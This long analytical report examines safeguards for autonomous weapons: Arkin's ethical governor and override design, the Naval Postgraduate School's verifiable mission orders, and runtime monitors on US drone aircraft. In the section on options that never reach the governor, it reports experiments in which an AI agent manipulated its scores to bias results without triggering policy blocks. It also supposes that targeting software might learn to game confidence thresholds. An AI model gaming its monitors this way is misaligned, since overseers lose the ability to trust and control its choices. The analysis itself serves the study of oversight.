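The second scenario concerned a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and the obligation to engage convoys applied. The governor searched for a position from which to release a 500-pound guided bomb. It rejected one that would have damaged the hospital and could not accept one that would have damaged the apartments. It approved the attack from a position that spared both buildings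 but might kill whoever was in the taxi.

The taxi example shows that the order in which the software tries weapons can put civilians at risk. In the invented weapon data, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. The drone carried four Hellfires, which together would have had about a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴, if the shots are independent) and might well have spared the taxi. The software never tried them because the bomb met the limit. The search order therefore settled whether 59 per cent was good enough, which is a question for a commander.

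These demonstrations show that the logic can run and that the parts fit together, but they give little evidence of how often the governor would be right. The simulation supplied correct labels and a correct map, and the designers already knew which answer they wanted. The designers did not compare the governor with human crews or with a simpler rule, and they flew no aircraft. A more informative test would feed the governor wrong labels and outdated maps, then count both the unlawful attacks it approves and the lawful ones it blocks. In his 2007 design report, quoted in Schneier (2008), *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin described his steps as "very preliminary".

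### Withdrawing weapons after unexpected harm

A companion component, the "ethical adaptor", deals with errors that get past the governor. After each attack, the robot estimates the damage and compares it with the forecast. Friendly and civilian casualties, and harm beyond what the target's military necessity allowed, add to a running score that the designers call guilt, though they state that the robot feels nothing. As the score rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them, after which the robot can still do reconnaissance.

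In a simulated test, a robotic helicopter dropped a guided bomb after forecasting no civilian harm. Ground forces then reported two dead civilians, the helicopter detected a badly damaged building, and the adaptor's score went up. The designers chose all the weights in the score arbitrarily. They also scaled the score down for important missions, so that the robot keeps its weapons longer. The adaptor resembles a cap on the number of attacks, except that it depends on somebody noticing the harm, so bodies under a collapsed roof may add nothing to the score.

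### Named people and the two-key override

The governor also needs someone to answer for its rules. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a companion report from 2009, describe a "responsibility advisor" that controls access to the mission software. They had built only part of it. Authorisation takes five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training. A server checks them.
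2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The screen shows the mission's obligations in plain language, one by one, along with related cases from the news. The operator must accept each of them.
4. The screen shows every prohibition that has changed or been added since the operator's training, again for acceptance.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

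The fourth step sensibly saves effort, since nobody would read the entire law of war before each flight, but it assumes that the operator remembers the rest from training. The report also assigns responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into a form that software can use. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School developed machine-checkable mission orders, which address that translation more directly.

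During the mission, an operator can reverse the governor's verdict in either direction:

| Governor's verdict | Operator overrides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No | Cannot fire |
| Refuse | Yes | Can fire |
| Permit | No | Can fire |
| Permit | Yes | Cannot fire |

One operator can stop an approved attack without explanation, but overriding a refusal requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator sees each prohibition the attack would violate, with the reasoning behind it, and must tick off each one. The system logs the override and immediately sends a message to military lawyers and international authorities for review. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped this review would discourage illegal attacks. The message makes the override harder to hide, but it does not make the log tamper-evident.

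The logic behind the table can let the weapon fire after both the operator and the governor have decided against it. The report combines the governor's verdict and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", which permits firing when exactly one of the two inputs is true. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop an approved attack, and the governor then detects a hospital and changes its verdict to a refusal. If the override is still switched on, the second row of the table applies and the weapon can fire. Separate signals for stopping fire and forcing it would remove the problem, and the two procedures differ enough that a fielded version would probably need them anyway.

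The team tested whether the advisor displayed the right rules. An experimenter played an untrained user and set up two missions. One was the cemetery case, and the other was based on video footage in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three men planting a bomb and was then told to kill the one who was wounded. The advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions both times. The team left it to later experiments to test whether such screens change what people do. There is reason to doubt it, since people often click through software licences without reading them.

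### Perception that the governor cannot check

Critics first objected that the governor depends on other software. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, called it a "back-end system" that relies on information from sensors and recognition programs that others had yet to develop. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he added that it had no inference engine. This is an overstatement, because the prototype included a logic interpreter. But the interpreter only combines the statements it receives, so it cannot detect that a group labelled as soldiers is a wedding party. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the same problem for wars in which fighters wear no uniform, because the situation must be classified before any coded rule applies.

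In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) described how much classification this takes. A robot hunting armed men must tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. To estimate civilian harm, it must also find and count the unarmed people nearby, including children.

Arkin and his colleagues conceded much of this. In their 2012 paper, they assumed accurate target discrimination but described it as beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines to overtake people eventually because of better sensors, faster processing and data from many vantage points. Until then, a robot whose certainty is below the required threshold can move to get a better view instead of shooting.

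Image recognition has improved enormously since 2012, so the critics' pessimism about what machines can recognise is now outdated. Their point about the governor's position still holds, because the certainty that the governor tests comes from the perception software itself. A false label like the Tornado's could therefore pass this check too.

### Whether the law can become code

Arkin argues that the law can be encoded because the necessary parts are already explicit. In an interview with Robohub, he said the work rested on first-order predicate logic, which consists of statements about objects and their properties joined by words such as "and" and "not". Armies already condense the law into short rules for soldiers. According to the responsibility report, badly worded rules of engagement have contributed to unlawful killings. A precise version tested by lawyers and engineers might prevent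 some of them.

Sharkey replied that some of the law's central terms have no definition a programmer could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense to identify a civilian, and the 1977 protocol defines one as a person who is not a combatant. Sparrow objected more broadly that the governor treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority, whereas real moral judgement depends on what an act means. Whether a killing is murder depends on intention, rights and legitimacy, which he thought no computer would be able to judge for the foreseeable future.

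This counts heavily against the name "ethical governor" and against any suggestion that approval makes an attack right, but much less against a ban on bombing within 500 metres of a hospital, which requires no theory of murder. Sharkey compares the governor to a thermostat, locked at a safe temperature, that a court makes the owner of a care home install. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, he says, because people made the moral decision. It still keeps the residents warm, and a veto can be useful in the same way without encoding all of the law, as long as commanders do not take it as a reason to send the weapon somewhere riskier.

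The encoding is weakest on proportionality. Sharkey separates an easy problem, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, from a hard one, deciding whether the military advantage justifies an attack. He imagines a strike near a school with 200 children, where good software might reduce the deaths to 50 without establishing that the attack was justified. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could perform the inference needed to judge proportionality. The 2009 search addresses the easy problem. For the hard one, it looks up a person's earlier answer, stored as a necessity number and a table of limits. According to Sparrow, the permissible harm depends on things that change during a battle, such as other ways of reaching the same objective and the chance of attacking later.

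Language models weaken this objection because they can discuss context and competing considerations, which the prototype's logic could not. But putting one inside the governor would raise the same problem as JudgeLLM in the checkpoint prototype, because nobody could test it fully.

Sparrow and Arkin both came to accept narrower missions as a partial answer. Sparrow grants that machines can identify military equipment fairly reliably in anti-submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on air defences, particularly inside a marked area with few civilians. He still worries that they may not recognise when a crippled ship no longer poses a threat. Arkin proposes "bounded morality", meaning that a machine need only meet moral standards in the situations it was designed for. They disagree over which situations qualify. Arkin's examples include clearing rooms and countering snipers, while Sparrow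 thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical against infantry or insurgents in cities for the foreseeable future. Sparrow's argument is stronger, because the easier cases depend on the targets being machines with distinctive shapes and signals.

They also disagree about how well an autonomous weapon must perform to be acceptable. Arkin considers a robot an improvement if it kills fewer civilians than soldiers would, and *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* describes his case that autonomous weapons could bring moral gains as the most compelling one. Sparrow replies that a soldier who wrongly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by showing that others kill three. A governor is easier to defend than the weapon it controls, since the relevant comparison may be with the same weapon without a governor. By that comparison, a governor would be worth having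 if it prevented more wrongful attacks than it encouraged, even if the weapon should not exist.

### A veto that two people can lift

If an operator and a superior can together force an attack that the governor has refused, none of its prohibitions is a hard exclusion. Arkin and his colleagues recognized this problem and drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who allows leaders to break the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe and requires them to bear the guilt. In their design, only a person may make that decision, and the robot then becomes an extension of a soldier. But they did not generally recommend forced overrides, and suggested that it might be wise to leave them out so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

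That is the better choice for protected sites, but a governor with an outdated map could block fire in defense of troops under attack because the map still lists a ruined warehouse as a museum. The second key is meant for such cases, but it adds little if the superior is looking at the same screen as the operator, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

Sparrow doubts a related proposal, that the robot should contact a person whenever it meets a hard moral question. He argues that recognising a hard question takes as much judgement as answering it, and that a robot that must contact a person loses much of the military advantage of acting quickly and operating in places without radio contact.

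Researchers also disagree about what the signatures achieve. Sharkey argues that blaming the commander may be unfair if the fault lies with a programmer or manufacturer. Arkin and his colleagues believe that explicit acceptance at each step solves the problem of responsibility, though they admit that their system won't settle every case. The typed name establishes who sent the robot and which rules that person saw, but not that the person could have foreseen a bus being labelled as a tank.

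### Options that never reach the governor

A newer objection comes from José Manuel de la Chica Rodriguez and Juan Manuel Vera Díaz, who work on AI at the bank Grupo Santander and study software agents that recommend decisions. In *Towards Selection as Power* (2026), they argue that a policy engine at the end of the process does not check the agent's power to choose which options reach it. An agent can offer only options that pass every rule while leaving out others that its principals would have preferred. The outcomes then drift from the rules' purpose even though every check succeeds.

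How much it matters that a weapon's targeting software can withhold options depends on what the rule is supposed to do. A hard exclusion around a hospital, for example, lets through only those proposed attacks that it does not forbid. If the attacks are described accurately, the software cannot get a forbidden one through by withholding or reordering proposals, so withholding options does not weaken the exclusion.

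The governor cannot compare permitted targets. Suppose two radars guide the same missile battery, and destroying either would disable it. One stands in an empty field and the other beside a farmhouse, where the expected harm is low but not zero. If the targeting software proposes only the second, the governor approves it because the expected harm is within the limit. This misses a chance to avoid the risk to the farmhouse. It is also a legal problem because, as Sparrow observes, the harm an attack may legally cause depends partly on the alternatives.

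The governor partly escapes the objection because, in step 4, once it has a target, it searches through weapons and release positions itself instead of accepting the proposed ones, although it stops at the first acceptable weapon. It does not search for targets, but a separate program could send it every possible target that the sensors detect. In De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz's similar system, a fixed program outside the agent's control generates the options and the agent only scores them.

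Their experiments also indicate where exclusions are vulnerable. They ran 15 financial tasks, some with an agent that manipulated its scores. Exaggerating the scores of favoured options biased the results without triggering a block in 83 per cent of runs, and setting all scores just above the pass mark did so in 75 per cent. If developers train a weapon's targeting software to get its proposals approved, it could learn to report confidence just above the required threshold, even without any intent to deceive. Excluding an area is less exposed to such tricks than excluding a type of target, provided that separate navigation equipment supplies the position.

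The bankers include hard limits in the first stage of their own filter, which removes every option that breaks an explicit rule. In two test settings with very strict requirements, nothing the agent tried succeeded, but the system also blocked every legitimate option. The tests used a small pool of options and few runs, so they illustrate the argument about exclusions more than they confirm it.

### What became of the design

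Researchers on machine ethics took up the governor more readily than the armed forces did. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that the governor is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. Arkin and a colleague rebuilt it to monitor the interaction between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. Other researchers used model checking, which systematically explores a system's possible behaviour, to see whether an autonomous aircraft would make and carry out plans involving ethical decisions. Model checking provides stronger evidence than two simulated flights, though it still depends on how well the model describes the world.

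Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he got little or no feedback from the Pentagon after handing in the project. Sharkey quotes a US defence advisory board as saying that treating unmanned systems as able to reason about morality distracts from writing appropriate rules of engagement. Arkin came to favour a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons until researchers could establish whether they would reduce civilian deaths, and he wanted humans to be able to override any such weapons during a mission.

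In his more recent work, Arkin tries to measure what the 2009 demonstrations could not. In December 2024, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced seven contracts under ASIMOV, a programme that develops numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it (DARPA, 2024). The programme does not build weapons or their algorithms, and its manager called it "wildly aspirational". Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* gives its length as 24 months.

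In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, his former co-author Alan Wagner and two engineers at Lockheed Martin, one of the contractors, propose a readiness score. A weapon gets 0 if the proposed use is illegal, 1 if the use meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and more if it exceeds that minimum. Letters mark qualities beyond the law, such as a deliberate effort to reduce civilian harm. The team's test case is the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, but this time they plan to generate many variants of the scene and score the weapon's behaviour in each.

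## The Naval Postgraduate School's machine-checkable mission orders

Arkin's governor checks each attack just before the weapon fires. Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee instead put the limits into the mission order, so that a commander can read and approve them, and software can check them, before launch. They developed the approach at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, mostly for robots at sea. The school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* explains that distance, harsh conditions and long periods on station limit an operator's control of such vehicles.

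The team's model is a ship's crew, which follows orders that already comply with the law and the rules of engagement rather than working out its duties from first principles during a mission. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report for the missile maker Raytheon, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) argue that an order for robots, like an order for people, probably needs rewriting if a commander cannot fully understand it.

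### Three levels of control

*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes how the robot's software divides work as a submarine's crew does. The strategic level does the job of the commanding officer and decides which step of the mission comes next. The tactical level, like the officers of the watch, carries out a step such as searching an area. The execution level moves the rudder and reads the sensors.

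The strategic level starts a step and waits for the tactical level to report how it ended, so it needs no code for sonar or steering. This keeps it very small, and one version in the logic programming language Prolog took 14 lines. A program that small easily meets Anderson's condition that people can analyse a guard completely. But it is not a policy engine, because the tactical software that drives the vehicle must also detect when a limit is close.

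The team would keep machine learning and automated reasoning out of the strategic level, because nobody can test them in every situation and no operator could reasonably be held responsible for the result. Better AI does not refute this argument, since it is about testing and responsibility. They accept AI at the tactical level, for example to recognise ships. The order can specify what to do if a recognition program reports failure, but it is harder to plan for a program that confidently identifies the wrong ship.

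### Three ways for a step to end

An order is a graph of steps. Each step can end in success, failure or an imminent constraint violation, which the team also calls an exception. An arrow for each outcome leads to the next step.

In one of their examples, an underwater vehicle has to search Area A, take a sample there, search Area B and then meet another vehicle in Area C. If the search of Area A succeeds, the vehicle takes the sample. If the search fails, it goes on to Area B. If it is about to break a constraint, it goes straight to the meeting in Area C.

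Earlier versions had only two arrows and treated a threatened constraint as a failure, which could be the wrong response. A vehicle that has found nothing in Area A can sensibly try Area B, but one whose position estimate has become inaccurate is no safer there. A step fails only when success looks impossible, so it continues if an engine doesn't start at the first attempt.

Because the graph has a fixed number of steps, a person can trace every route through it by hand. The team first banned loops so that every mission had to end. They later allowed loops with a time limit that guarantees an exit, because a drone following a lifeboat has to repeat the same few steps for hours.

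### Attaching limits to steps

A constraint can cover the whole mission or only certain steps. In the search example, the vehicle must know its position accurately throughout. Until it leaves for home, it must also stay 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles* (Davis, Brutzman and colleagues, 2016) gives further examples, such as clearance to enter an area for a set period.

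*PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml* (Brutzman, 2019) is an example of an order for an armed drone that protects a merchant ship from pirates, written in a language that both people and software can read. The entry for a step can include an operating area and a duration, such as 6,000 seconds for tracking the merchant ship. Getting permission is a separate step, in which the drone sends the commander its identification of each boat. It may then warn the pirates only if the commander approves. Otherwise it returns to tracking.

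Every route to the attack passes through that permission step. But if the drone later concludes that the pirates it is watching are attacking, it can attack them without asking again. The approval may be out of date by then, for instance if a fishing boat has joined the group.

*Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) shows the same mission in drawings that attach several kinds of constraint to steps, including a time limit, low fuel, low ammunition and the authority to use lethal force. The file has no separate entry for constraints. It mentions lethal force only in the step descriptions, which are notes for human readers, so a program following the file would have no condition about that authority to test before opening fire.

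### A false signal from a hospital ship

In the team's hardest mission, an enemy secretly boards a hospital ship and attaches transmitters that imitate a warship's signals. The enemy hopes that a swarm of armed drones defending friendly forces will attack the ship.

The team wrote two orders for the drones. Under the first, the drones detect the signals, move towards the source and attack, which may sink the hospital ship. The second adds identification and a human decision. Brutzman (2020) published the second order as *HospitalShipEmDecoy3.Defender.EthicalControlOODA.xml*. The table follows the diagram of this order and takes the remaining arrows from the file. "Default" marks arrows that the author left out and a general rule supplies.

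| Step | Action | After success | After failure | If a constraint is about to be broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Set the signal strength that counts as a threat | 22 | 22 | 99 |
| 22 | Activate the swarm | 23 | 23 (default) | 99 |
| 23 | Receive threat signals | 24 | 24 (default) | 99 |
| 24 | Move to the threat | 25 | 25 (default) | 99 |
| 25 | Identify friend, foe, neutral or unknown | 26 | 26 | 99 |
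| 26 | Ask the commander to confirm the attack | 27 | 36 | 99 |
| 27 | Attack | 99 | 99 (default) | 99 |
| 36 | Fall back and regroup | 37 | 37 (default) | 99 |
| 37 | Search for intruders | 99 | 99 (default) | 99 |
| 99 | Return for recovery | End | End | End |

The false signals exceed the threshold, so step 23 succeeds and the drones approach the hospital ship. They identify everything nearby and ask the commander for permission regardless of the result. The commander sees that the source is a hospital ship and refuses. The drones fall back, search for the intruders for 100 minutes, and then return.

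If a drone is about to leave its operating area during step 24, the tactical software reports an imminent violation, and the third arrow takes the drone straight to step 99. It goes home without attacking or searching. Every earlier step has the same arrow, so in this order an imminent violation always ends the mission. That protects the hospital ship, but an enemy who learned how to trigger this response could send the defenders away.

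The default rule is more suspect because if the author gives no arrow for failure, the drone does whatever it would have done after success. A drone whose receiver breaks down permanently in step 23 would therefore still move towards a threat it had never detected. The commander's decision in step 26 makes this tolerable here. A rule closer to default deny would send the drone home whenever an arrow was missing.

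### The missing check in the published file

In the file, last modified on 16 February 2020, step 24 leads to step 27 instead of step 25. A drone following this order would approach the source of the signals and attack without identifying anything or asking anyone. The order would therefore permit the attack on the hospital ship that it was supposed to prevent. No other arrow leads to step 25, so the drone could never reach the human decision or the search for intruders.

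This mistake is easy to make and did no harm in a demonstration, but checking an order before launch should catch it. A test log from the Naval Postgraduate School suggests that one kind of check missed it. A program checked every possible sequence of outcomes in each order for infinite loops. It tested 93 paths in the order with the human decision and found no loops. It also tested 93 paths in the order without that decision. The extra steps would have added paths if they had been reachable, so the program probably tested a version with the same mistake.

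A different check would have exposed the error by deleting the permission step and testing whether the drone could still get from the first step to the attack. In a correct mission order it could not, but in the published file it can, through steps 21, 22, 23, 24 and 27. A program can check this in one pass through the graph, without listing every path.

That matters for larger orders, because the number of paths can grow very quickly. An order with 20 steps in a row, each with three possible continuations, would have about 3.5 billion paths (3²⁰). According to the test program's instructions, testing a large mission could take "days, years, or decades". For the lifeboat mission, the program tested 1,363 paths and found infinite loops in 49. In some of those, the drone just keeps following the boat until relief arrives, so a person still has to decide which loops are faults.

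The pirate order has similar gaps. It includes a step for low fuel and another at which people watching the attack can interrupt it, but no arrow leads to either. The drone checks for new orders after a round of the attack, so the commander would still have some control.

### Checking an order against an ontology

The team's more ambitious check uses an ontology, which is a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they may relate to one another. Their mission execution ontology defines missions, steps, constraints and vehicles. They wrote it in OWL, a standard language from the World Wide Web, so that existing reasoning software can search an order for contradictions. Its rules include the following:

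- A mission starts with exactly one step.
- Each outcome of a step leads to at most one next step.
- The vehicle can reach every step from the first one.
- The vehicle can carry out every step and can recognise when it is about to violate any of the constraints.

Under the last rule, an order's validity depends on the particular machine that receives it. An order to stay 1,000 metres from other ships is not valid for a drone that has no sensor to detect them. A planner can then choose another vehicle or change the mission before launch. A build log from the Naval Postgraduate School records software checking the format of the sailor-overboard order and converting it into statements for the ontology.

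The third rule would have excluded the hospital ship file, but OWL makes such rules hard to enforce because it treats a missing fact as unknown, whereas a safety check should usually treat it as false. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that a rule meant to restrict an order can instead lead the software to infer things that nobody mentioned. For example, if a rule required a permission step before every attack and an order had none, the software might infer that the step existed but had no name. The team was looking at SHACL, another web standard, as a way around this.

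The ontology also depends on what people enter about the vehicle. The 2022 paper assumes that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise when it is about to violate a constraint, and it does not model what each constraint means. An engineer might record that a drone can recognise hospital ships when it can do so only in clear weather. The order would pass the check, but the drone might still fail to recognise a hospital ship in bad weather.

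Even simple factual errors can get past a format check. Both published files define the operating area as a single point, which has no boundary to stay inside, and give its longitude as 121.506. A note beside it gives a position in Monterey, at nearly 122 degrees west. Western longitudes are negative by the usual convention, so the point as written lies in the Yellow Sea, off China. Adding the minus sign would still leave it about 35 kilometres from the position in the note. The format is valid, so only someone who compared the number with the note or looked at a map would notice the error.

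### Trials at sea and in simulation

The team tried earlier versions of the software on two unmanned submarines. Phoenix, 6 feet long, went to sea in the mid-1990s. Its strategic level decided what to do by reasoning from rules and facts. This worked, but the researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For Aries, a larger vehicle of the early 2000s, they used a fixed set of steps and outcomes and checked all the possibilities. Neither submarine carried ethical constraints, so the sea trials support the use of branching orders but provide no evidence about the third arrow.

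Brutzman and colleagues tested orders with all three arrows in simulation. In the sailor-overboard mission, a drone finds a sailor in the water and follows them until rescue. The software announced each step and a person entered the outcome. This kind of test is a good way to find a wrong arrow, but it cannot show whether a real drone would notice that it was about to get in a rescuer's way. The team also displayed the layouts of all four missions in its own vehicle simulator and recommended field experiments as later work.

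### Proving which orders a commander gave

The 2020 report also proposes that commanders digitally sign their orders and that ships, aircraft and ground units keep a shared ledger of every message sent and received. If an enemy captured a drone, used it to attack a neutral ship and blamed the drone's former commander, a complete ledger with no order for the attack would support the commander's denial. The ledger could also show that a message granting or withdrawing permission never arrived.

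The ledger, which the team had not yet built, would keep a tamper-evident record of the orders but not of how the drone carried them out. To learn which arrow the drone took and why, investigators would need the drone's own log, which may be lost with the vehicle.

### Situations the order does not mention

An important advantage of this approach is that people can settle difficult questions while they have time to think. A military lawyer can follow an arrow to see what the drone will do if the commander refuses. If the weapon's behaviour came entirely from machine learning, the lawyer would have to rely on a sample of tests.

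But the arrows cover only what the planners thought of. The pirate order has steps for pirates who retreat and for pirates who attack, but none for pirates who surrender. If pirates surrender while the drone is firing at their boats, only a constraint could make it stop in response, and neither the diagram nor the file includes one for surrender.

The team responds that the order doesn't need to name every event, because every step must end in one of three ways and the order specifies what happens next for each. If a search program crashes or takes too long, the strategic level treats this as a failure and continues with the plan. Anything else that goes wrong can lead to the default exception, which sends the vehicle home. This works well for breakdowns that the vehicle can detect, but it doesn't help with surrendering pirates, because a drone without a program for recognising surrender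 would report that the attack was going well.

A valid order can also be a bad one. The team wrote the reflex order against the hospital ship as an example of what not to do, yet it passed the test for infinite loops. The ontology can establish that an order is complete and free of contradictions, but a person still has to know that it is wrong to attack the source of a signal without identifying it.

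Brutzman and colleagues accept this because they believe algorithms cannot replace human responsibility. They want commanders to approve only orders they understand, and they want robots to earn qualifications as sailors do, through simulated missions that include attempts to provoke a violation. This approach is reasonable for a drone that guards a ship or follows a lifeboat, where planners can list most of what might happen. It is much less convincing for a patrol through a town, where the graph would either omit a great deal or grow too large for a commander to understand.

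## Runtime monitors and geographic boundaries on US drone aircraft

The Naval Postgraduate School's orders protect people only if a drone can detect that it is about to break a limit and do something safe instead. Aircraft engineers have a general method for this called runtime assurance. Untrusted software flies the aircraft, a runtime monitor checks the result, and a simple fallback takes over when a limit is close. The method has saved a dozen F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The US Air Force is now buying armed drones whose piloting software it can replace in mid-flight, which makes a monitor outside that software more useful.

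### The monitor, the switch and the fallback

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269 for short, sets out the method for software that nobody can certify in the usual way, such as a neural network that flies an aircraft. Aviation authorities normally want evidence about every component before the aircraft flies. Under F3269, designers can leave the complex software unverified if they verify the four parts around it:

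- An input manager checks incoming data. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and compares measurements with one another.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits.
- A recovery function provides the fallback, such as a fixed climb or turn.
- A switch passes on commands from either the complex software or the fallback, never from both.

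*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the standard, which they helped revise. The trusted parts need the same level of assurance that the complex software would have needed on its own, which is practical only because they are simple. The idea goes back to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, reliable controller backs up a more capable one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to the field, contrasts this abrupt switch between controllers with filters that adjust unsafe commands gradually. A switch is better suited to a command to fire, which can only be passed or blocked.

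Designers set two limits: one the drone must never cross, and an earlier one at which the monitor hands control to a fallback. For example, if a drone must never fly below 100 metres and its fallback needs 40 metres of height to stop a dive, the monitor might act at 150 metres. The system is working as intended while the fallback has control between 150 and 100 metres, but has failed if the drone drops below 100 metres. A higher trigger would give more protection but interrupt more safe flights, so ASTM asks designers to state an acceptable rate of false alarms.

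The method works only where the monitor can detect a problem and the fallback can also fix it. If *D*ₘ is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *D*ᵣ the set in which some fallback keeps the aircraft safe, then the system covers

*D*ₘ ∩ *D*ᵣ,

the conditions that belong to both sets. ASTM requires designers to work out this coverage and to use the system only within it.

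### How the method saved a dozen F-16s

The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot, who can faint under high acceleration or lose track of which way is up. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

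The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the path is clear. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee from an allied country who fainted in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

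Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count, probably because it is older, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions. Air Combat Command reported that, before the Air Force adopted the system, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If each pull-up was an independent trial, that result rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 with 95 per cent confidence. The saves since then are stronger evidence because they involved real pilots in trouble, but they do not show how often the system activated unnecessarily.

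Runtime monitors are unusually well suited to preventing ground collisions because the danger is physical and easy to define, the terrain doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The software also doesn't need any information about the pilot's intentions.

### Mission software sold separately from the aircraft

The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The service wants 500 ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026.

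Each aircraft has two kinds of autonomy software. Flight autonomy handles basic flying and keeps the aircraft safe. Mission autonomy works out how to carry out a person's instructions. An officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* called it "essentially the pilot in the seat". The two connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of interface standards that the government owns. It published them in July (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*).

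The Air Force can buy mission autonomy separately from the aircraft, mainly to create competition. This prevents any supplier from locking in the Air Force, as an official explained in Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, moving software between aircraft takes hours instead of months.

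On 24 February 2026, Anduril changed the mission software on a YFQ-44A in mid-flight. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. Anduril's own software, Lattice, then repeated the tests before the aircraft returned. In April, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched among three companies' software in one flight, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), a legal commentary published at West Point.

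The separation did not prevent a YFQ-42A from crashing shortly after take-off on 6 April. Ryan reported in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new design. An autopilot belongs on the flight side of the division, the side that is supposed to keep the aircraft safe whatever the mission software does. Putting software on that side doesn't make it trustworthy, so a monitor there still needs all the testing F3269 requires.

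The aircraft also began firing missiles in July, when a YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target. Anduril told Breaking Defense (2026) that the software received a target track, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft then fired. The YFQ-42A launched the same type of missile in November (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). That month Hivemind also flew several CCAs in formation using tactics for long-range air combat (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

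The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. By that account, the aircraft as tested is not an autonomous weapon system. The release also describes the aircraft carrying out the firing sequence by itself "within pilot-defined parameters", but it does not list the parameters or explain what enforces them. If the parameters included a class of target and an area instead of one chosen target, the aircraft would become an autonomous weapon without any visible change to its design.

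### Who should own the monitor

When the Air Force replaces Hivemind with Lattice, any limit written into Hivemind is removed too. Lattice may have its own version of the limit, but somebody has to test it, and again after each update. Three suppliers that each release a monthly update would produce 36 versions a year. A government-owned monitor separate from all three suppliers' software needs a full test only when the monitor itself changes. ASTM designed the 2021 edition partly to allow such software upgrades without repeating most of the certification.

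Government ownership also makes a monitor easier to review. The Lieber Institute notes that many suppliers keep their algorithms secret, which limits how thoroughly government lawyers can examine them. The lawyers could read every line of a government-owned monitor's code. A supplier that wins contracts by completing missions also has a reason to assume that a limit leaves ample margin.

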